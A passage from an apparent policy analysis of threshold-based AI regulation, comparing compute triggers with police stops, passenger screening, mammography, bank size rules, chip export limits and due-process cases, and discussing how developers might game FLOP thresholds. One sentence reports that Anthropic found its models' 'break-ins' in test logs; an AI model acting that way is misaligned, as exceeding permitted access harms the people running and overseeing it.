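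Frisks found weapons more often after the ruling. NYCLU (2019), a report by a civil liberties group, found that over 93 percent of recorded frisks between 2014 and 2017 turned up no weapon, compared with 98.5 percent before. Some of that improvement may not be real, because the success rate also rises if officers leave fruitless stops unrecorded. Unrecorded stops were still enough of a concern in 2025 for the court's monitor to have them studied, in CUNY ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025).

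### Matching air passengers in the EU

European governments run a much larger trigger that includes a second check. Airlines send passengers' reservation details to a national unit before each flight, and a computer compares the details with police databases and set patterns of suspicious travel. According to the European Commission (2020), a staff member must review every match before anyone makes a decision that harms the passenger.

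The reviewers reject most of the matches. The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2022), noted that in 2018 and 2019 the automated system had wrongly matched at least five out of six of the people it identified. In Germany in 2019, only 1,960 of 111,588 technical matches, less than 2 percent, remained after review, according to *Passenger data at German police many matches but far fewer hits* (2021). The larger number includes duplicates.

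Poor data explains many of these errors. Airlines collect reservation details to sell seats, and the records often lack a date of birth, so the system can match a passenger to a wanted person who merely has a similar name. The EU's data protection board, the EDPB (2021), noted that the system flagged 0.59 percent of passengers in 2019, and that officials passed on 0.11 percent to the police or other authorities. Over a year's air traffic, even these low rates would mean that the system flagged about 5.5 million people, of whom officials cleared 4.4 million on review and passed on 1 million.

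The court nevertheless upheld the system, reasoning that the false positives limited its usefulness without making it useless, and that its suitability "essentially depends" on the human review working properly. It also barred governments from applying the system to all flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable, according to the press release for the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). In effect, the court allowed the widest use of a weak trigger only where there was reason to think the base rate was higher.

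Reviewers confirm that a passenger fits the database entry or the pattern, not that the passenger has done anything wrong, so a confirmed match is not necessarily a success. The figures also don't show how many dangerous passengers the system missed. The EDPB also doubted some of the claimed benefits. In one of the Commission's 13 case studies, the system identified a convicted fugitive whom an ordinary border check would have caught anyway.

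### Airport screening for COVID-19

Missed cases were the main problem when American airports screened passengers for COVID-19. From January to September 2020, staff checked travelers from certain countries for fever and asked about symptoms and exposure. *Risk Assessment and Management of COVID-19 Among Travelers* (Dollard, Griffin and colleagues, 2020) reported that 766,044 people were screened and 298 were referred for a public health assessment. Only 35 of those referred had a laboratory test, and nine tested positive, about one for every 85,000 travelers screened.

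The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which ran the program, transferred about $57 million to the Department of Homeland Security to support it. Those payments alone come to more than $6 million for each case found. Besides looking for cases, the program gave every traveler a card advising them to stay at home for 14 days and collected contact details for state health departments.

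Two other studies suggest how many infected travelers such checks missed. Shaum, Harlow and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 cases reported in Colorado following screening at selected US airports*, matched 14 confirmed cases to 8,272 screened travelers who went on to Colorado. That is about one in 590, although some of the 14 may have caught the virus after landing. Mouchtouri, Bogogiannidou and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of imported COVID-19 cases worldwide*, found that entry screening at airports around the world in early 2020 caught 5.2 percent of 271 imported cases, while health services found 77.5 percent.

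Fever was a poor proxy because people with COVID-19 tend to be most infectious when symptoms appear or earlier, and some never have symptoms. Others could hide a fever with ordinary medicine, and many people with a cough had something other than COVID-19. The CDC stopped the screening in September 2020, eight months after it began, and recommended testing travelers before departure and after arrival. Laboratory tests could also show how poorly the screening worked.

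### Breast cancer screening

The accuracy of mammography, the X-ray test for breast cancer, is much better known. Lehman, Arao and colleagues (2017), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography*, analyzed nearly 1.7 million American examinations and followed up the results. The test flagged 86.9 percent of women with cancer (its sensitivity) and cleared 88.9 percent of women without cancer (its specificity).

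Since only about six women in a thousand had cancer, the predictive value was 4.4 percent. In every 10,000 examinations, doctors called back about 1,160 women for further tests, and 51 of them had cancer. The examinations missed cancer in about eight other women. More imaging then cleared most of the women without cancer, so about a quarter of those recommended for biopsy had the disease.

By predictive value alone, this respected medical test did worse than Chicago's list did at identifying people who would be involved in a shooting.

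| Program | Flagged | Share confirmed | What a false positive could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago's list, 2013 | 426 people | 6.8% became shooting victims or faced arrest for a shooting within a year | More police contact; suspicion after a shooting |
| New York frisks, 2004–2012 | 2.3 million frisks | 1.5% turned up a weapon | A pat-down in public, sometimes with force |
| EU passenger matching, 2018–2019 | 0.59% of passengers (2019) | At most one in six survived human review | Usually nothing, if the reviewer spots the error |
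| U.S. airport screening, 2020 | 298 travelers | 3% tested positive, though most had no test | A medical assessment, perhaps a trip to a clinic |
| Mammography | 11.6% of examinations | 4.4% had cancer | More imaging, sometimes a biopsy |

### Why people accept false positives in health

A woman called back after screening usually gets a better test soon afterwards, and a clear result ends the matter. No test could show that a person on Chicago's list would not be involved in a shooting, and every officer could still see that person's score.

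The burden of a false positive is also smaller in medical screening, and the person who bears it stands to gain. A biopsy is unpleasant and waiting for the result can be frightening, but a woman accepts this because the test might save her life. When police frisk a man, any benefit goes to other people. Chicago's list might have been easier to defend if the police had used it only to offer help to possible victims, which was part of its original purpose.

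Health programs also tend to apply the same rule to everyone in a broad group, such as all women of a certain age or all passengers from certain countries. In New York, officers chose whom to stop, and they mostly stopped black and Hispanic residents, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong. Singling people out in that way would have caused resentment even if the policy had had a higher success rate.

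These differences are matters of degree. Mammography finds some slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, so some women have unnecessary surgery, and doctors have long disagreed about at what age screening should begin. Public health measures can also be coercive. Early in 2020, for example, travelers from the Chinese province of Hubei had to quarantine for 14 days on arrival. Passenger matching is a police program, but a court found it tolerable because a human check came before any serious consequence. The consequences of a positive result seem to matter more than whether a doctor or a police officer is in charge.

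### What carries over to AI

Low base rates affect tests of AI models as much as tests of people. If 2 percent of models were dangerous, only about 14 percent of those flagged by a test as accurate as mammography would be dangerous, close to the 13 percent for the compute trigger in the worked example. No existing test of dangerous capabilities has a known sensitivity or specificity, so there is little reason to expect a first-stage AI trigger to do better.

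Second tests also carry over to AI restrictions, provided they come before the serious consequences, as they do in the European passenger system. The Commerce Department forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's models before testing them. An emergency can justify restricting first, but every false positive then remains under the full restriction until testing ends.

A second test for AI will usually be less conclusive than a biopsy or a search of someone's pockets. Researchers could count fruitless frisks because an officer either found a weapon or didn't. But if a developer adds safeguards to a model and nothing bad happens, the model may have been harmless or the safeguards may have worked. The nearest substitute for AI is often a comparison, such as Anthropic's check of whether weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do. Such a comparison can show that a restriction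 would achieve little, but not that the model is safe.

The police figures from Chicago and New York are evidence that officials can keep using a very inaccurate trigger for years, particularly when nobody has to publish the results. They don't show that 93 or 98 percent of the models above a compute threshold are harmless. New York's 1.5 percent describes millions of similar encounters, whereas only dozens of frontier models exist, and each generation differs from the last.

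Most objections based on personal liberty don't apply to AI restrictions either. A company that must file a safety report isn't humiliated like a person being frisked, and its size and lawyers make it better able to object. But companies do have legal rights, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed, and some AI restrictions fall on individuals. The June directive banned foreign users regardless of what each had done, and that ban deserves the same suspicion as a police tactic that treats a whole group as suspects.

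Feedback could distort AI data slightly differently. Anthropic learned of its models' break-ins by reviewing its test logs. A developer that reviewed none would have had nothing to report. If regulators treat the number of reported incidents as a measure of danger, they will direct more scrutiny at the developers that search most thoroughly and give the others a reason not to search. Asking each developer how many logs it searched, as well as what it found, would reduce the problem, as success rates do for police searches.

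Chicago's experience also shows the risk of reusing a trigger for a new purpose. A score meant to find possible victims ended up in arrest reports and decisions about whom to prosecute, although nobody had shown that it was accurate enough for those uses. The 10^26 cut-off could be reused in a similar way. The American state laws use it mostly for disclosure, but the proposed California ballot measure would put it in a law with prison terms for executives.

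## How regulated parties respond to a threshold

A company that knows where a threshold lies can plan around it, unlike a tumor, which doesn't grow differently when a clinic changes its screening rules. The company may train a smaller model, which could also be less dangerous. Or it may game the rule by lowering the measured figure without reducing the danger.

### A simple model of bunching

A developer stays below a threshold when complying with the duty that applies above it would cost more than the developer would gain by crossing. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and the training run a developer wants would earn $15 million more than the largest run it could do below that threshold. A duty costing $20 million would deter it from crossing, but one costing $2 million would not.

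The value of crossing the threshold depends on how far past it the developer wants to go. If every extra 10 percent of compute is worth $15 million, the $20 million duty deters developers that want to exceed the threshold by up to 13 percent, and the $2 million duty deters only those within about 1.3 percent. A developer planning a run of twice the threshold would lose $150 million by stopping short, so neither duty would change its plans. Models therefore bunch, with an unusual number just below the threshold and a gap just above it.

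Light duties should therefore cause little distortion. If the heavier tier of the American state laws costs a company $2 million a year and the company's profit margin is 20 percent, $10 million in sales above the $500 million revenue line would cover that cost. Only companies expecting revenue between $500 million and $510 million would have a reason to hold back.

### Banks near an asset threshold

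Banks provide some of the best evidence on bunching because there are thousands of them and they report their size every quarter. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed new duties, including annual stress tests, on American banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and heavier duties on those with more than $50 billion. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, found that banks were bunching under $10 billion. According to MReport, a trade publication, 77 percent of the quarterly observations between $9 billion and $11 billion fell below $10 billion in the five years after the law passed, compared with 48 percent in the five years before. The researchers found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion.

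Some of these banks were probably delaying crossing the line, not avoiding it. A consultant told MReport that the banks wanted to prepare for the extra costs first. Banks approaching the line also tended to slow their growth and then cross by buying another bank, presumably to spread the new costs over a bigger business.

*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) estimates the cost of the duties from the bunching. It models regulation as a tax on profits that jumps at each threshold, then estimates how large the jumps would have to be to produce the observed bunching. The estimates are 0.41 percent of annual profits at $10 billion and a further 0.11 percent at $50 billion. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the total is about $4.2 million a year, or the pay of 52 compliance officers. The same method showed no cost at round numbers with no legal significance,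 such as $20 billion, or at the real thresholds before the law passed.

By the same arithmetic, a bank with $10 billion in assets would pay only about $660,000 a year, yet banks visibly bunch just below that size. This is consistent with the model, because a bank slightly over the threshold can get back under it by selling a few securities. A light duty can cause visible bunching even though it affects few firms and changes each only slightly.

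Banks' own surveys gave much higher costs than Alvero and colleagues found, so there is reason to be careful with AI developers' estimates of what regulation costs them. The researchers also simulated the whole industry and found that Dodd-Frank would increase the largest banks' market share, even though those banks faced the strictest rules. Medium-sized banks held back their growth, and fewer small banks entered the market. A compute threshold could similarly protect the leading AI developers if it discouraged companies just behind them from catching up.

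### Balance sheets at the end of the year

Banks can also reduce a figure temporarily, while officials are measuring it, a practice called window-dressing. Regulators score the world's largest banks on how much damage their failure would do to the financial system, using 13 indicators reported as of year-end. A bank that scores in a higher band must hold extra capital equal to 0.5 to 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments adjusted for risk.

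*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) compared large banks near the edge of a band, which had more to gain from a small reduction in their score, with banks farther away. It covered 70 banks from 2010 to 2022. The two groups behaved similarly until the rules took effect in 2016. After that, banks near an edge cut their derivatives contracts significantly more at year-end, even though these contracts made up less than 7 percent of a bank's score. The paper attributed to the rules year-end reductions of €30 trillion in the contracts' face value, about 5 percent of the world total and half of the usual year-end drop.

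The reductions can change which banks the rules cover. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2014 and 2020, up to 13 banks faced lower capital requirements because of lower year-end scores, and three escaped designation. Pliszka and Schlam, in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, found that the designated banks cut their year-end exposures by about twice as much as other banks and reversed the cuts early the next year. Such temporary cuts do little to make a bank safer.

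The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, disagrees, arguing that American data from 2018 to 2023 do not make a "clear, compelling, and incontrovertible case" for window-dressing. That standard is very demanding, and the Forum's members would benefit from its conclusion. Still, American banks may behave differently from the international sample.

An AI developer can't window-dress its training compute in the same way, because the total only goes up. Revenue is easier to manipulate, because all three state laws use the previous calendar year's figure. A company close to $500 million could try to delay some sales until January, within the limits of accounting rules.

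### Cash deposits and defensive reports

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Some customers avoid a report by splitting a transaction into several smaller ones. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime in 1986. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler with a large casino debt had gone from bank to bank buying checks for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the government had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Later that year, Congress removed the need to prove this knowledge.

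An anti-avoidance rule can also produce false positives. Small businesses that handle a lot of cash may deposit less than $10,000 at a time for ordinary reasons, such as an insurance policy that covers only that much cash on the premises. In 2017 the Treasury Department's tax inspector general reviewed a sample of structuring seizures and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

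Banks themselves over-report under a different rule, which requires them to report transactions they find suspicious. A missed report can lead to a large fine, while an unnecessary one costs relatively little, so banks file when in doubt. The Treasury's financial crimes office received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. When the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions about their 2017 filings, the median bank had heard back from law enforcement on about 4 percent of its reports. That figure understates how many reports are useful, since investigators can search the database without telling the bank.

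The economist Előd Takáts modeled excessive reporting as a problem of crying wolf. As fines for missed reports rise, banks report more and more transactions, until the reports no longer help officials tell suspicious transactions from ordinary ones. California's AI incident rules have not led to excessive reporting, but they could if the state combined a vague definition of an incident with heavy fines for failing to report one. The Office of Emergency Services would then have to find the serious cases among the trivial ones.

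### Chips designed to fit the limits

The best-documented case of avoidance in AI involves chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that reached limits on both processing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. The performance score was a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and the limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it reached both limits.

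About a month later, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the A100's processing performance but a lower data exchange rate of 400 gigabytes per second. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so changing one was enough to exempt the A800. In 2023 Nvidia modified its newer H100 in the same way to make the H800. The slower connection made it harder to train a model on many chips at once, though engineers could partly work around this. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

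In October 2023, a year after the first rule, Commerce dropped the data exchange condition, which brought both chips under the controls. It also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, partly to stop companies from getting around the limit by combining many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400 in the new rule. The H20 was much slower than the H100 at training models, but it had faster memory, so it could match or beat the H100 at some of the work of running them.

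In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip around a cut-off, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government did not halt sales of Nvidia's H20 chip until April 2025. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration reversed that decision three months later.

American policy has since loosened on selling chips to China and tightened on renting them out. The government now licenses some sales of the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping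 powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also imposes limits. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent could buy the chips with US approval but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

Companies can also get around a rule on sales by renting. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company could rent time on a chip it couldn't legally buy. On November 16, 2026, Commerce issued a rule on chip sales to overseas data centers that serve companies in restricted countries. The rule covers data centers in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licenses for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). It takes effect 90 days after its announcement (Inquisitr,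 *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips*, 2026), so companies have until February to adjust.

Nvidia's designs were lawful and public. The company made them because a modest change to an existing chip was enough to stay below the threshold and avoid losing a very large market. AI developers have much less reason to avoid a safety filing, but a threshold that kept their models off the market would give them an incentive similar to Nvidia's.

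### Moving a model's measured compute

Developers can also lower a model's FLOP count without making the model proportionally weaker. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several ways to do this. One is model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and trains the larger one, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. The experiments collected in the paper suggest that this uses 20 to 76 percent less compute than training the larger model from scratch.

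When a developer expands an existing model, whether it crosses a threshold can depend on whether the original model's compute counts. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, then expands it with another 6 × 10^25. The total is 1.3 × 10^26, above the American threshold, but neither stage exceeds it alone. Under the European Commission's guidelines, both stages count, as does the compute used to train existing models that a developer merges. California's law also counts the original training run and later "material modifications", though it is less clear how this applies when another company trained the original.

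Expansion still saves compute when every stage is counted. If it halves the compute needed, a developer could use 8 × 10^25 FLOP in total to match a model that would otherwise take 1.6 × 10^26, and would accurately report a figure below the threshold.

A developer can also use less compute in training and more on each request. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that making up for a hundredfold cut in training compute takes 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request. By their rule of thumb, the smaller model normally needs a tenth as much compute per request as the larger one, so it would end up using 10 to 100 times as much as the larger model. If a request to the larger model costs one cent, the developer would pay 9 to 99 cents more per request. These extra costs would cancel out the savings from avoiding a $20 million duty after 20 million to 220 million requests, which a popular chatbot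 could receive within a day.

However, the smaller training run would save far more money than avoiding the duty would. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a 10^26 FLOP run costs around $100 million. A developer with few customers, or with customers willing to pay for solutions to difficult problems, might therefore choose the smaller run even without a legal reason to.

### Avoidance or efficiency

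Avoidance of a compute threshold is hard to recognize because developers have always tried to get more from each FLOP, since chips and electricity are expensive. A model that stays below 10^26 FLOP because of a better training method looks the same in a compute count as one that stays below because of the law.

A cut in compute is better evidence of avoidance if it makes little commercial sense or if the developer reverses it after a reporting date. An unexplained cluster of models just under the threshold would also suggest avoidance. Internal documents could establish a developer's motive, but outsiders seldom see them. Motive matters for deciding whether to punish a developer, but much less for safety, because the model is equally dangerous whatever the reason for the cut.

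Public data can't yet show whether developers are bunching below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Compute estimates based on a model's performance are too rough to show which side of a nearby threshold the model is on. There are also too few models to distinguish bunching from chance. If ten models fell within 20 percent of a threshold and each was equally likely to be on either side, eight or more would be below it about 5 percent of the time.

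Six of the 33 models that Epoch AI placed above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 exceeded that threshold by no more than about 20 percent. If many developers had been keeping their models just below the threshold, there would have been a gap in that range. But the European duties only began to apply that August, so these models are better evidence of what developers did before the rule applied than of how they responded to it.

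McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's models doesn't settle the question either, because he didn't say how far below 10^26 they were. Avoidance seems an unlikely explanation, since Anthropic volunteered the information and has recommended a threshold ten times lower. A developer that already has one model above the American threshold would also gain little by keeping the next one below it. It would avoid a transparency report on that model but would still have its duties as a company. The incentive is stronger for a developer that has never crossed the threshold.

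### When using less compute makes a model safer

Heim and Koessler reasonably argue that a developer that trains with less compute to escape the rule also reduces the danger, because less compute produces a less capable model when the model design and training method stay the same. They add that benchmarks are easier to game because a developer can change one score without changing the model's general capabilities much.

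This argument is strongest for large cuts in compute. Under the scaling rule that Pistillo and Villalobos use, training with a tenth of the compute would raise a model's prediction error by about 41 percent. If a developer needed to cut compute by only 13 percent to get under the threshold, the error would rise by about 2 percent, which is barely detectable. Small cuts therefore let developers avoid the restrictions with almost no reduction in danger, although any cut-off treats nearly identical models differently.

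The argument fails when a developer also changes its methods. A developer that switches to distillation, or relies more on reinforcement learning, can reduce total compute and keep most of the capability. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that better algorithms have a similar effect over time. Their defense is therefore strongest over the few months in which a developer's methods stay roughly the same.

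### Rules that are harder to avoid

Lawmakers could ban steps taken mainly to stay below a threshold, as Congress did for cash deposits. Such a ban would be hard to enforce against AI developers, who could nearly always say that they were saving money. A person who deposits cash at ten banks in an afternoon has fewer plausible explanations, but the government still seized a lot of lawfully earned cash under the deposit law.

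Counting rules are more practical because nobody has to prove a motive. Pistillo and Villalobos propose covering a distilled model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, or applying a threshold ten times lower to distilled models. For expanded models, they would at least halve the threshold. They thought regulators could manage this because fewer than 40 organizations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024. That number has probably grown since, and a rule based on the teacher would cover many harmless small models.

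The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP also discourages avoidance. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 can't be sure it will avoid designation, so it has less reason to stop there. But this power also reduces the predictability that made a compute threshold attractive.

Using several indicators helps only if lawmakers combine them well. The 13 indicators for large banks feed into one score, so a bank can reduce whichever is cheapest to change, and many cut their derivatives. The first chip rule covered only chips that met two conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing one. A developer can also avoid the heavier tier of the American state laws by staying below either the compute line or the revenue line. If exceeding any one indicator's threshold triggered the duty, a developer would have to stay below all of them, but there would be more false positives.

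Regulators can make window-dressing less useful by measuring an average instead of a single day. The Basel Committee (2026), which sets international banking standards, published final measures against window-dressing in October. The law firm Orrick (2026) describes a Federal Reserve proposal to average some of the indicators that determine large banks' capital requirements. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported on December 1 that the Fed was preparing to finalize its rule. State AI laws could similarly average a developer's revenue over two or three years.

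The proposal would also reduce the size of each step in the capital requirement from 0.5 to 0.1 percentage points. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, moving up one step would then require $1 billion of extra capital instead of $5 billion. Critics of financial thresholds often object to large jumps. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank, calls them "compliance cliffs" that distort firms' behavior. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* also warns of cliff effects, but says a simple size test is transparent and leaves little room for arbitrage.

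Splitting a duty into smaller steps can reduce the compute lost to bunching, but it doesn't eliminate bunching. Suppose lawmakers split the $20 million AI duty into five $4 million duties at rising levels of compute, and every extra 10 percent of compute is still worth $15 million at each threshold. Each duty would deter developers who planned to exceed its threshold by up to about 2.7 percent, compared with 13 percent for the single duty. If developers' plans were spread evenly, about as many would hold back overall, because there would be five thresholds, but each would give up much less compute, and the total loss would fall by about four fifths.

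Evidence from American banks broadly fits this. After Congress relaxed the bank rules in 2018, regulators replaced the single threshold at $50 billion with smaller increases in duties at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) found that after the change there was less bunching below $50 billion and that about twice as many banks grew past it each year. New bunching appeared below $100 billion, where banks faced new kinds of requirements, and was weaker below $250 billion, where the rules mostly tightened existing ones. Several banks crossed each of the new thresholds, but too few for firm conclusions.

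Lawmakers can divide reporting and testing duties into steps like these, but a ban on releasing a model is harder to divide. If a ban depended on a FLOP count alone, a developer slightly over the line could escape it entirely by cutting compute slightly. If the count instead triggered a test, and the ban depended on the result, the developer would lose most of the benefit of that cut, provided that officials could also test models just below the line.

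## Notice, reasons and review

A developer whose model fails a government test will want to see the results, dispute them, and have someone other than the testers decide who is right. This takes time, and meanwhile a dangerous model may stay in use or a harmless one may stay off the market. In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process sets the minimum procedure, and courts decide what it requires using a test from a case about disability benefits.

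In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the government could stop paying a disabled worker before giving him a hearing. George Eldridge had received benefits since 1968, according to Justice Powell's opinion, and in 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire about his health. After consulting his doctors, the agency wrote that it thought his disability had ended, gave its reasons and let him reply in writing. He could have had a full hearing after the payments stopped, but argued that it should come first. The Court disagreed, after weighing three things:

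- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much more procedure would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure

Powell thought mistakes were fairly unlikely because the decision relied mainly on medical reports. He also thought that, because disability benefits didn't depend on financial need, the typical loss was smaller than for people on welfare, who already had a right to a prior hearing. Anyone who won the later hearing would get all the missed payments, as *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, also notes. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge had meanwhile lost his home and furniture.

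### How error rates affect the procedure owed

The two sides in Mathews disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Hearings had reversed 58.6 percent of the decisions that reached them, but only 3.3 percent of all decisions. Neither figure is the true error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and some people with good cases never do. Powell warned that such statistics rarely settle whether a procedure is fair.

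The test can still be put as an inequality. An extra safeguard is worthwhile if

rC > K

where C is again the cost of restricting a harmless party, r is the amount by which the safeguard lowers the chance of doing so, and K is the cost of the safeguard, including any harm from dangerous parties that it delays restricting or wrongly clears.

In the worked example, about 87 percent of the models above the middle cut-off were harmless. Suppose a hearing costs $1 million and would clear half of these, so that r is about 0.43. For the filing duty, where C was $1 million, the hearing would save an average of $430,000 per model, less than it costs. For the ban, where C was $1 billion, it would save an average of $430 million. Wrongly clearing one dangerous model in ten would add only about $26 million to the hearing's expected cost. Courts seldom do this calculation openly, though Judge Richard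 Posner used similar reasoning in 1997 to uphold Chicago's parking-ticket hearings, which the officer who wrote the ticket didn't have to attend.

A legislature can avoid having to hold hearings about danger by making the proxy itself the legal test. In Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe (2003), a man on the state's public sex offender register wanted a hearing to show he was not currently dangerous. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him because the register listed everyone with a relevant conviction, dangerous or not. Likewise, a developer in California could dispute its FLOP count before paying a fine, but not whether its model is dangerous.

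*Mathews* therefore helps with mistakes in applying a proxy trigger, but not with a bad choice of proxy. A developer could challenge the law itself as irrational, but would probably lose. As Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks facing AI restrictions, courts uphold ordinary economic rules if they can think of any legitimate reason for them.

European law requires more than fair procedure. Under the principle of proportionality, an EU measure must suit its aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose a burden out of proportion to its benefit. A ban could fail this test even after a fair hearing. Separately, the right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles people and companies to be heard before EU officials make an individual decision against them, to see their file, and to receive reasons.

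### An airline passenger list, an insurer and a nurse

American courts have reviewed preventive restrictions with very different amounts of procedure.

| | No-fly list | MetLife | Kaci Hickox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and reasons | Before 2014, no confirmation of being on the list and no reasons | A proposed decision with written reasons, then a hearing | A court petition with sworn evidence from a health official |
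| Who reviewed the decision | Government officials, then a federal judge | The council that made it, then a federal judge | A state judge |
| Speed | Four years from lawsuit to ruling | 15 months from designation to ruling | One day from petition to ruling |
| What the court required | Notice, reasons and a chance to reply | An assessment of how likely distress was and what designation would cost | Clear and convincing evidence that the restrictions were necessary |

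The no-fly list bars people from flights when officials have a reasonable suspicion that they pose a particular kind of terrorist threat. In Latif v. Holder (2014), 13 American citizens who couldn't board flights sued the government. Officials had refused to confirm or deny that they were on the list when they complained through the government's redress program. Judge Anna Brown applied the Mathews test and accepted that the government had a compelling interest in security. But she found a high risk of error, because the standard for listing someone was low and people who didn't know the accusations couldn't correct them. She ordered the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and, if so, to give them reasons they could answer. Where the evidence was secret, the government could provide an unclassified summary or show the material to a lawyer with a security clearance.

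Four months later the government told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list. Under a process revised in 2015, Americans refused boarding can learn whether they are on the list, ask for an unclassified summary of the reasons, and reply in writing. The head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision, which a federal appeals court can review. The Ninth Circuit upheld this process in Kashem v. Barr (2019), although it includes no live hearing and lets officials withhold some of their reasons.

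Even limited notice can expose simple mistakes. In 2004 an FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list by ticking the wrong boxes on a form. She learned the cause only by suing, and a judge ruled in her favor in 2014.

MetLife, a large insurer, received much more procedure and still won in court. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of American regulators, can place a nonbank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's financial distress could threaten the economy. The council studied MetLife for 17 months before designating it in December 2014. In MetLife v. FSOC (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer canceled the designation because of the council's reasoning. The council's guidance had promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but the council assumed that MetLife was in distress and considered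 only the consequences. It had also refused to consider what the designation would cost the company.

In terms of the earlier formula, the council had estimated the harm but left out its probability and the cost of a false positive. Its reasonable defense was that the statute concerns what would happen if a company got into distress, and that regulators are bad at predicting which companies will. The government dropped its appeal in 2018. The council added both omitted factors to its guidance in 2019 and removed them in 2023.

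MetLife is a trial judge's ruling about a financial statute, so it doesn't bind AI regulators. But if Congress let an agency designate dangerous models case by case, a developer could cite MetLife to argue that the agency must explain how likely the danger is and consider the cost of acting. The argument would not work against a FLOP threshold that a legislature wrote into a statute.

The quarantine case was much quicker. Kaci Hickox, a nurse, returned from treating Ebola patients in Sierra Leone in October 2014. New Jersey isolated her for about three days before she went home to Maine. Maine's health commissioner, Mary Mayhew, asked a court to keep her away from other people until the 21-day incubation period ended. In Mayhew v. Hickox (2014), Judge Charles LaVerdiere found that Hickox had no symptoms and so was not infectious. He required her to accept monitoring, coordinate her travel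 with health officials and report any symptoms, but let her go out in public.

Judge LaVerdiere could decide within a day because doctors already knew when a person with Ebola becomes infectious and because the state had to prove its case. A judge reviewing an AI restriction would have no comparably simple test of danger, and might have to choose between the developer's tests and the government's. The incubation period also gave the quarantine an end date, which an AI restriction would have only if officials or lawmakers set one.

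### Rebutting the presumption in Europe

Under the AI Act, the provider bears the burden of proof. When it notifies the Commission, it must report its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, the provider can then make either of two arguments.

The first argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider should support this with benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is unfinished, and ideally with details of the model's design and data. The evidence has to cast manifest doubt on the presumption. The Commission compares the model with the leading ones at the time of notification and considers how far it exceeds the threshold, so a mediocre model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have a better chance than one at 5 × 10^25. The providers of several false positives on Epoch AI's list,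 such as the large models that trailed the leaders, could probably have used this argument.

The second argument is that the model, though advanced, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider can't rely on its safeguards to show this. The Commission reasons that a model whose risks need safeguards still has those risks, and that the provider's duties exist to keep the safeguards working. That is sensible, but it leaves few obvious ways to make this argument successfully for an advanced general-purpose model.

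If the Commission plans to reject a provider's arguments, it must send a draft decision first, give the provider access to its file, and explain the final decision. The provider has to carry out its duties in the meantime, and Article 52 sets no deadline for an answer. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially. Making a provider comply while it waits is reasonable as long as the duties are mostly testing and reporting, but it would be much harder to defend if exceeding the threshold kept the model off the market.

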